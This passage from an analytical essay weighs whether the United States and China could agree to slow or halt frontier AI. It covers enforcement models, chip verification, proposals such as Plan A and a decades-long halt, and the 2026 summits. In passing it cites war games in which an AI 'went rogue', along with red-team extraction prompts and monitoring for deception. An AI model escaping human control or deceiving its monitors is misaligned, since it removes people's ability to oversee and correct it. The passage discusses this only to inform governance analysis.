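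When the danger is low, by contrast, the threat to restart is believable, but a halt prevents less harm and a cheater takes less of a risk. When Gan lowers the simulated danger of a race to 28%, an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost is enforceable only until month 0.1, or about three days. At half that cost, it is enforceable until month 5.3.

The zone of possible agreement can still be wide in such cases if enforcement is ignored. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% if both countries pause, 6% if one advances and 12% if both do, with everything else as in Gan's baseline. Each country values the halt at 2.71 and the race at 1.84, so both would accept a halt if neither could cheat. But a breakout is now worth 3.90, and the critical window is almost 27 months. Monitoring would have to cost less than half as much as in the baseline for an agreement to begin.

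### What the cost of monitoring includes

Gan chose illustrative numbers for the value of control, the danger of racing and the cost of monitoring, so these dates are not forecasts. The model ignores false alarms, and its cost of monitoring includes the resources used but not the danger of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman instead treat the monetary cost as negligible and identify the danger of exposing secrets as the obstacle to an agreement.

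Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring looks far too high if that cost is only money. The monitoring needed at the start of the halt costs each country 0.86, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI at full speed. Monitoring AI development seems unlikely to cost more than the development itself. If monitoring cost a tenth as much, the critical window would be about three weeks, and the agreement could last much longer.

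Monitoring could expose secrets, and that loss could cancel out that saving. In Gan's baseline, an agreement can begin only if each unit of monitoring costs less than 47. If inspectors and equipment cost 3, a loss of 44 or more from exposed secrets would rule out a halt. Counting exposure only as a cost understates the problem, because the other country can also use what it learns. For example, an American inspector who learned how to disable Chinese data centres would give Washington a new reason to break the agreement.

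### The case that verification is feasible

People who think governments can verify an AI agreement usually start with the chips. According to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, the equipment for large-scale AI development is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because so much of it is needed. One company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues likewise consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

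The AI Futures Project gives the most optimistic numbers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Even 1% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 would be only about $7 billion.

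Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the Plan A group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, partly by following manufacturers' customer records. The group calculates that a country hiding the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed to Plan A and recommended grants for organisations developing the monitoring equipment. These are therefore supporters' estimates, and nobody has tested them in a real agreement.

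The group also says it is very uncertain about secret projects. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A commenter puts the group's median at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before accounting for the chance of later discovery.

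Finding 98.5% of the world's AI chips wouldn't be enough to enforce a cap as low as 10²⁴ operations, the point at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The remaining 1.5 million chips, running together at 40% of their peak speed, would reach it in about half an hour. The AI Futures Project relies instead on the monitored projects staying ahead of any secret one because their computing power keeps growing. This defence works better in a slowdown than in a halt, when the monitored projects would stop advancing. It also conflicts with the remedy for a shrinking window, because the same growth makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

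Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a country could not secretly avoid data centres by spreading its training over many ordinary machines. The largest successful training run across scattered locations reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Hiding such training will become easier if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with much less computing power.

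### What engineers still have to build

Inspectors could start with the simple visits described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which they count chips and install cameras to check that none leave the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, but says they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Counting also shows only where the chips are, so a data centre can hold exactly the declared number and still be training a forbidden model.

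*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world as evidence of what the chips are doing. The method wouldn't require a processor that both sides trust. The recordings don't prove compliance by themselves, so someone would still have to check that they match the work the operator declared.

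Checking a random sample of computing jobs could keep verification affordable. If inspectors check 1% of the jobs in a data centre and a forbidden project needs 500 jobs, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. This assumes that the records are complete and that inspectors can recognise a forbidden job. Inspectors might also need to see some information that the operator wants to keep secret.

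Chips that report on their own use might reveal less to inspectors, but they would have to resist tampering by the government that holds them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists tamper resistance as an open problem, along with protecting owners' data, cost, and the time needed for large-scale development. Scher and colleagues would therefore start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms. They acknowledge that this access could leak sensitive information.

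*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a judgement that the most demanding forms of AI auditing are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". These include short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, all of which a suspicious government would want. Much of the verification system is still missing. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends creating a consortium to develop the technology, setting up facilities to test it and building a fully verifiable data centre.

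Limits on research, which Scher and colleagues also want, are harder to check than limits on chips, because an improved algorithm can start as an idea in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready for use, and others might prove undesirable. Reviewing a rival's training code would expose the kind of secret that worries Vaynman and Volpe.

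Technical studies can make verification look easier than it would be between governments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses technical feasibility but sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also considers politics and still finds workable approaches for some agreements, though not for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. He argues that research now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. Either government could begin that research without the other's agreement.

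Two governments might begin with chip counts and cameras and add better equipment later, because in Gan's baseline the response window is longest at the start of a halt, when the least monitoring is needed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. The agreement in Gan's baseline stops being enforceable at month 18.9, so equipment that took one year would arrive well before then, but equipment that took two would arrive about five months too late.

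## Proposed terms, from incident channels to a halt

Proposals for a US-China agreement on AI range from an emergency phone line to a ban on frontier training that could last for decades. The table lists seven, roughly in order of how much they would limit frontier AI. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's slowdown, and the halt in the last row comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The last column gives a judgement for late 2026 that allows for cheating.

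| Terms | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China | If the other side cheats | Plausibly in the zone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and exchange of testing practice | Some know-how | Some know-how, and admitting accidents | Little harm | Yes |
| Safety measures in parallel | Nothing it wouldn't choose anyway | The same | There is no promise to break | Yes, but it is hardly a deal |
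| Published safety research | Some of its lead in safety methods | Less, since it has less to publish | The rival learns for free | Yes, except for sensitive tests |
| Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists | Little, since its best models are closed | Open release of its strongest models | Nobody can recall a released model | Yes for preventing theft, doubtful for open release |
| Thresholds that trigger pacing | Slower research just as its lead is growing | Slower research, probably later | Serious if the cheater is already ahead | Perhaps, if the threshold looks distant |
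| Plan A | Its lead in algorithms | Open release, and the hope of overtaking in compute | Serious, though both could destroy new data centres | Only if both come to fear the race more |
| Halt lasting decades | Its whole lead, and long-delayed benefits | The chance to win, and long-delayed benefits | Possibly decisive | Only if both see extreme danger and are patient |

An incident channel gives both countries a small benefit while they keep racing, so each is better off with one, however much it values the race. A government would sign whether it badly wanted a halt or would reject every possible one. Agreement on the terms at the top of the table therefore can't show whether a zone of possible agreement exists for those at the bottom.

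### Incident channels and testing practice

Brookings proposes regular contact between technical experts from the two governments. Each side would explain how it tests models for a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. The two sides might also promise to call each other when something urgent happens. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggests that they compare how they organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

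Both countries would get earlier warning of accidents, and Beijing might value the warning more than Washington would. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders think they have their own labs under control and worry more about an American company rushing out a model it can't contain. It suggests that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions.

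A partner that lied about its tests would do little harm, since each country would still have its own tests. The larger risk is that a partner would use what it learned to attack. Singer would therefore withhold some information, including the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge of biology that could help make a weapon.

Finding people who want to discuss the same thing may be harder. When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted to discuss export controls. Singer thinks the chances are better now, partly because Shanghai AI Lab has since built its own tests for extreme risks. One of Anthropic's founders said the lab's results resembled his company's. Unofficial talks have also continued, and Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application,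 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that they cover loss of control, cyberattacks and biological threats. These terms are almost certainly in the zone of possible agreement.

### Safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) sets out the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because it thought this served its own security, whatever the other did, and any binding agreements would be a bonus. The two would still talk so that each could borrow good ideas. China could learn from American research on controlling frontier models, and the United States could learn from China's system of registering and testing models.

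Talks between officials require no trust, because neither side relies on a promise. Sheehan argues that in a long enough conversation, officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. That might stop each government from assuming that the other has abandoned safety, which makes racing look more urgent.

One precedent is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As Brookings points out, each country thought this restraint was a good idea regardless of what the other did, and they negotiated only the announcement.

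Parallel action leaves out precautions that benefit each country only if both take them. Suppose a country gives up 3 units of benefit to take a precaution that prevents 2 units of harm at home and 2 in the rival country. A country that takes it alone ends up 1 unit worse off, so neither does. If both took it, each would give up 3 units, avoid 4 units of harm and end up 1 unit better off. A pause in frontier development may be such a precaution. Sheehan accepts that safety in parallel might not be enough.

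### Publishing safety research

The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on controlling models. It argues that secrecy brings no lasting advantage, because hiding a good safety technique makes it more likely that someone else will build a model they can't control. The United States might gain even if it alone published, since Chinese developers could use the techniques in their own models, including the ones they release openly.

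The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

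AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the systems they protect. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways joint work could backfire: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as a safety technique that also improves performance. Safety research can therefore bring a competitive advantage. Sheehan offers a useful rule of thumb: a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

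Bucknall and colleagues apply their four tests to four areas of research:

- **Verification methods** are among the safest to share. A way of proving how much compute a training run used probably doesn't help anyone train a better model. One partner could hide a flaw that let it fake compliance, but developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.
- **Protocols**, such as common standards for reporting accidents, are also fairly safe because they mostly write down what both sides already know.
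- **Shared infrastructure** is riskier, since a partner could use the same computers and software to build more capable systems.
- **Evaluations** of models are riskier too, because a test for help with nuclear or biological weapons may contain sensitive information itself.

Testing is therefore one of the harder areas for diplomats to start with. Singer's exclusions would help, as would discussing how to run tests instead of running them together. Verification research looks like a better place for joint work, since it carries less risk and any later limit would need it.

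### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Criminals could get a dangerous model by stealing its weights, the internal numbers that training produces. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to build a data centre secure enough to resist even thieves backed by a foreign state. It cites estimates of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a large one, which is very little for the industry. Each country gains from better security whether or not the other improves its own. Better security also keeps out the other government's spies, so the two could agree on security standards more easily than on a promise not to steal.

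Criminals can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. A ban on releasing the strongest models openly would mainly restrict China, and Brookings expects Beijing to see such a demand as an attempt to hold back its industry. Washington would also have trouble explaining the demand, because it has promoted open models for their "geostrategic value" and its unpublished licensing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, according to the Center for American Progress. Brookings would leave release policy out of the talks and have experts work together on making open models safer, though it concedes that nobody yet knows how.

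A delay in open release might be easier to accept than a ban. Suppose Chinese developers kept any model with dangerous hacking skills closed for 90 days while software companies repaired the flaws it could find. The developers could still offer it free to users abroad afterwards, although a model can lose much of its appeal in three months. Chinese banks and ministries would also benefit from the repairs. Everyone would notice a violation at once, but the model would already be out, so the threat of retaliation would have to deter even a single violation. Some experts took Xi's speech in July as a hint that China might restrict open release if security problems arose. If they are right, a delay for the most dangerous models is plausible, perhaps with something in return.

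### Thresholds that would trigger pacing

The Center for American Progress also wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to pace frontier development. It took the phrase from China's state broadcaster, which had asked Washington to distinguish such threats from "merely technological competition". The definition could start narrow and widen later.

IFP proposes a more detailed design for limiting AI that does AI research. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and how much of it is too much. Once a company crossed that threshold, incentives would encourage it to move chips and staff from this research into serving customers, building applications or making AI safer. Progress could still be much faster than today, but the design aims to prevent jumps as large as Mythos Preview from happening every week or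 every day. IFP asks the two governments only to harmonise their guidelines and discuss verification, so a binding joint threshold would go further than its proposal.

A sceptical government gives up little by signing conditional terms like these. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that research will ever cross the threshold, and expects to lose 5% of what it values about the future if pacing begins. Its expected loss from signing is then 0.5% of that value.

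The United States and China would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic's tests suggested that AI progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026. A threshold based on the speed of progress could therefore have triggered a slowdown under Anthropic's tests but not under Epoch AI's.

Timing is another problem, because the first country to cross the threshold would have to slow down just as automated research was increasing its lead. That country would probably be the United States, so China would be relying on a promise about work it couldn't see inside American companies. The promise wouldn't mean much unless inspectors were in place before anyone reached the threshold.

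IFP also wants Washington to extend its lead. It estimates that the United States has about 10 times China's AI compute and is about eight months ahead in capability. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 times, and all the measures together could, in the best case, extend the capability lead to more than two years. American companies could then slow down for a while without being overtaken, but this would also reduce the United States' need for a joint limit. Beijing, meanwhile, would be discussing shared dangers with a government that was cutting off its chip supply.

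### Plan A

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for slowing down without stopping altogether. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents it as a story in which a US-China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its authors call it a recommendation and not a prediction. The deal has four stages:

1. In 2029 the two countries declare their chips to each other and stop new training runs while they negotiate.
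2. Training resumes in inspected data centres, under a ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate for both countries.
3. In the mid-2030s they halt at AI that matches the best human experts, and put vast numbers of these systems to work on safety.
4. Around 2040 they go on to superintelligence. If they still can't make it safe, the halt continues.

Companies would have to publish how they train their models. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as wanting openness about "everything but the model weights". Keeping the weights secret would make it harder for terrorists or covert projects to use the models, so the plan also bans open release of frontier models.

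Kokotajlo describes the exchange in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, because Chinese developers could read the American ones. It would keep its lead in compute, and the deal would lock in some of that lead. China would no longer face the prospect of an American superintelligence while having nothing comparable of its own. Americans would get more time to make AI safe, a lower risk of war, and some protection against a company or a president using superintelligence to seize power at home.

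Negotiators could adjust the American concession by changing how much research is shared. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that full research transparency would make about 38% of AI progress available to covert projects and give outsiders about 90% of the information that matters for safety. If isolated auditors read the research first and passed on only what was relevant to safety, those shares would fall to 24% and 40%. That would protect more of Washington's lead, but Beijing would get less from the deal.

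#### If the deal breaks down

Both countries would build more data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could restart at a much higher speed. To address this risk, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets each country disable the other's new data centres.

One method is a kill switch that would make chips in the United States need a regular code from China to keep working, and chips in China need one from the United States. Under the other, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the owners would destroy the chips before they were captured. Both countries would then fall back on smaller agreed stocks of chips that reflected the balance of power before the deal. Kokotajlo is open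 to countries other than Canada and Mongolia, and thinks others might want the jobs and influence.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this puts each economy at the mercy of its main rival. A leader might use the switch in a quarrel over something else, and a country that depended less on AI would lose less by doing so. The warning would also be less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but the only sign of a dangerous AI project might be a dispute between experts.

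The same critique finds no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 discovers a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. Kokotajlo replies that even this would be better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure. That is a fair defence of the plan as an improvement for the world, but a government deciding whether to sign would still want to know how a dispute could be decided against it.

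#### Who would want it?

*Five counterintuitive insights* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the two countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, and at 20% if there is no slowdown. It also gives a roughly 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in that time, and about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes it. If these two failures never overlapped and always ended in disaster, the plan would succeed 30% of the time. The chance of a great future would then be 0.3 × 95%, or 28.5%, which is still higher than the 20% without a slowdown.

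A less frightened government would reach a different answer. If it thought a good future was 60% likely without a deal, Plan A would be an improvement only if failed deals still turned out well at least 45% of the time. If it thought a good future was 90% likely, that threshold would rise to 88%. The arrangements for a breakdown therefore matter most for persuading the least frightened governments.

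Kokotajlo doubts that Beijing would want Plan A today, because it probably believes that time is on its side and doesn't take loss of control very seriously. He expects this to change if China realises it isn't catching up. He thinks the United States may be less likely than China to end up wanting a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. On this evidence Plan A is outside the zone for now, though its authors give reasons why that might change.

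### A halt that could last for decades

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. Besides capping training compute, it would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would end only when conditions were right, for instance after researchers had spent years solving alignment problems. Existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

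Without the ban on research, the cap would soon become less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, in which case the same gain would take less than two and a half years.

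Washington and Beijing would also have to hold other countries to the halt, since one between just the two might last only until another country caught up. They would start with a two-member executive council that could admit others. Countries that joined could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would face export controls and sanctions, and eventually measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their projects. This would give the two powers a shared interest in keeping rivals out, but it could require Washington to punish an ally, or Beijing to punish Russia. If either doubted that the other would do so, the halt would be worth less to both.

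Cheating would do the most harm under a halt, because the countries that complied would have gone so long without advancing their AI. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using today's AI, accepting that there would be less warning time if a country cheated.

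They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. Whether it is enough depends on how long the halt lasts and how patient the government is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the benefits a halt would delay make up half the value a country places on its future, and that the halt would remove the whole 10% danger. A government that discounts the future at 5% a year should then accept a delay of about four and a half years. At 1% a year, it should accept about 22 years. If the danger were 25%, the government with the 5% rate should accept about 14 years. A government should therefore accept a halt of several decades only if it thinks the danger is unusually high, is unusually patient, or both.

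A halt also needs a treaty that lasts. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A estimates that an international slowdown would have a 50% chance of surviving each decade. At that rate, a halt would have a 25% chance of surviving two. This is one reason Plan A favors continuing to build more capable AI and using it to speed up safety research. According to the test quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a full halt is better if the deal would be stable and more capable AI would add more danger than help, while Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and the new systems would be safe and useful.

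### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of a halt and supporters of modest talks can agree on how to begin. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building and work up to their full treaty, which they say is how arms control has usually developed. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods of nuclear verification, which helped advance arms control agreements. Brookings accepts that the talks might cover red lines and release restrictions once the two sides have some trust.

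But small steps can also take the place of larger ones. Brookings wants any international forum that grows out of the talks to stay "rigidly non-regulatory", so the steps it proposes are meant to stop well short of a limit. A president who has signed an agreement on incident reports can tell worried voters that the problem is under control. *Five counterintuitive insights* warns that even a real slowdown can use up political will and a country's lead if it comes too early or is badly run.

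Successful safety work can also reduce the demand for a limit. Suppose the danger is 15% in a race and 5% under a pause. By the earlier formula, a government should give up as much as 10.5% of the value of survival for the pause. If parallel safety work cut those dangers to 10% and 4%, it should give up only about 6%. The lower demand is harmful if governments believe the danger has fallen when it has not.

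War games run by Kokotajlo's team suggest that a large agreement could instead follow a shock. In about 100 games, the players for the United States and China often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually after an AI had gone rogue, when it was too late. The games are weak evidence about real governments, because they were designed by people who fear this outcome. Still, if a shock does produce an agreement, the most important small steps are those that would let the two countries carry it out quickly.

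By that standard, sharing advice on red teams does less than verification research, agreed definitions of dangerous capabilities and a reliable record of where the chips are. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could leave China not knowing where all its own chips are. Beijing might then want a deal but be unable to prove it was complying, and Washington might mistake the missing chips for evidence of a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

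He also now thinks Plan A should have begun with American regulation at home. The government could, for example, require AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, instead of perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%, and that China would slow down too because it relies so much on American ideas. Washington could then invite Beijing to match the rule. Unlike an incident channel, the rule would slow American companies, so adopting it would be evidence of what Washington was willing to give up for a slower race, and a matching Chinese rule would be similar evidence about Beijing.

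## What the talks of 2026 and domestic politics reveal

Neither government has published the minimum terms it would accept in an agreement limiting frontier AI, so outsiders have to infer them from its actions. Actions that require a sacrifice are the best evidence, but the diplomatic record contains few of them. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time, but mostly agreed to keep talking.

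### From a nuclear pledge to the Beijing summit

At a summit in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the pledge mainly as a beginning. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he calls it "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could do something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem very interested.

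That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, they quietly explored reviving talks about an emergency channel. The Wire China cites American media reports that the summit agenda had three AI topics: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Slowing development was not among them. Neither government has confirmed these reports.

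The two governments described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced only a dialogue. Unlike a dialogue, a protocol might oblige China to act on its open-weight models. Stan notes that nobody signed anything on AI, and that the US trade representative said chip export controls never came up.

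Washington also took hostile steps around the time of the summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Beijing had reasons to talk that had little to do with AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's emphasis on stable relations as an attempt to gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. A government with that aim might welcome an AI dialogue even if it would reject any limit.

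### Conditions and refusals before the Washington summit

Reuters reported in July that US and Chinese officials would hold AI talks in September, the first such dialogue under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Each side took the other's interest in talks as a sign of weakness. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted guardrails because America was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government that believes its rival is negotiating from weakness has a reason to hold out for better terms, so these beliefs could delay a deal that would benefit both.

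Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for the talks, which observers widely took to be Beijing's own. The United States should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and it should first prove that any rules would work equally well against American companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked whether Washington shouldn't investigate its own companies and have them audited by outsiders before asking China to restrict model releases.

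The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing's demand about American companies is closer to being met than it sounds. State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The federal government had also held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework. But that framework is secret, so Beijing can't check how strictly it binds anyone. Washington would lose little by publishing it, and would learn whether Beijing was serious about the demand.

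The Center for American Progress also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest China comes in the record to suggesting a limit, though calling regulation "possible" doesn't commit Beijing to it. The American proposal was milder. According to Reuters, Washington raised the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

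On 8 September, Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't. He was due to lead the American side in the talks, so this was close to an official position. Stan reports that Beijing dismissed the AI industry's slowdown proposal as fearmongering, which lends Bessent's claim some support. But Beijing may reject a proposal from American companies it distrusts and still consider one from the American government.

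### The Washington summit

Xi arrived in Washington later that month. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The article interprets this as opposition to guardrails, though taken literally it would describe a freeze. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

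The two governments then published separate statements. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and create a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House also announced a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement uses only "AI". If the two governments can't give the same account of what to call the technology,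 they will find it harder to agree on which training runs to forbid.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working groups and crisis channels as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. Such contacts would help any later agreement, which would need officials who already knew each other.

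### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said publicly that he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI.

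The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", which is much narrower and, unlike "any military decisions", might not cover a drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

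China's published accounts don't mention it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence". Xi's remarks use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, so the two leaders apparently used different terms.

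| Summit | What American officials announced | What China announced | What both put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments | No signed agreement on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | The dialogue and the channel, in separate statements |
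| Shenzhen, November | Minimum guardrails, and humans in military decisions | Coordination on safety risks, and AI under human control | No matching text on guardrails or military decisions |

The missing text doesn't prove that Bessent invented the military understanding. Xi may have agreed to it in conversation and preferred not to publish it, perhaps because China's armed forces hadn't approved any wording. But an unwritten promise is easy to deny, and the two sides haven't acknowledged the same one.

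Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction. He said American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models, but that keeping humans in control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". This is close to the distinction CCTV had asked for in September. The two governments may agree that some dangers are separate from the race, even though they disagree about whether chip controls are part of it.

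### What a refusal can show

If Bessent meant his September remark, Washington is in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma and could gain from an enforceable joint pause. In the game called deadlock, a government would reject a pause even if China joined, so it wouldn't need to give China's refusal as a reason.

The remark is also a convenient excuse, because blaming Beijing spares an administration from telling worried voters that it would rather race, and doing so has no downside unless Beijing offers to pause. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American calculation.

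A rough calculation suggests that Bessent's remark is only weak evidence that Washington would accept a verified joint pause. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that Washington would accept one and that it is in deadlock. Suppose also that a willing government that distrusts China would give Bessent's reason 90% of the time, and that a deadlocked one would use it as an excuse 60% of the time. Hearing the remark should then raise the observer's estimate that Washington is willing from 50% to 60%.

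An offer from Beijing would reveal much more. Suppose Xi publicly proposed that both countries stop frontier training for six months under mutual inspection. If a willing American government would start discussing inspections 80% of the time and a deadlocked one only 20%, then discussions would raise the estimated chance that Washington is willing from 60% to about 86%, and a refusal would lower it to about 27%. Neither government announced such an offer at the three summits.

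The details of Washington's reply would also help to explain a refusal:

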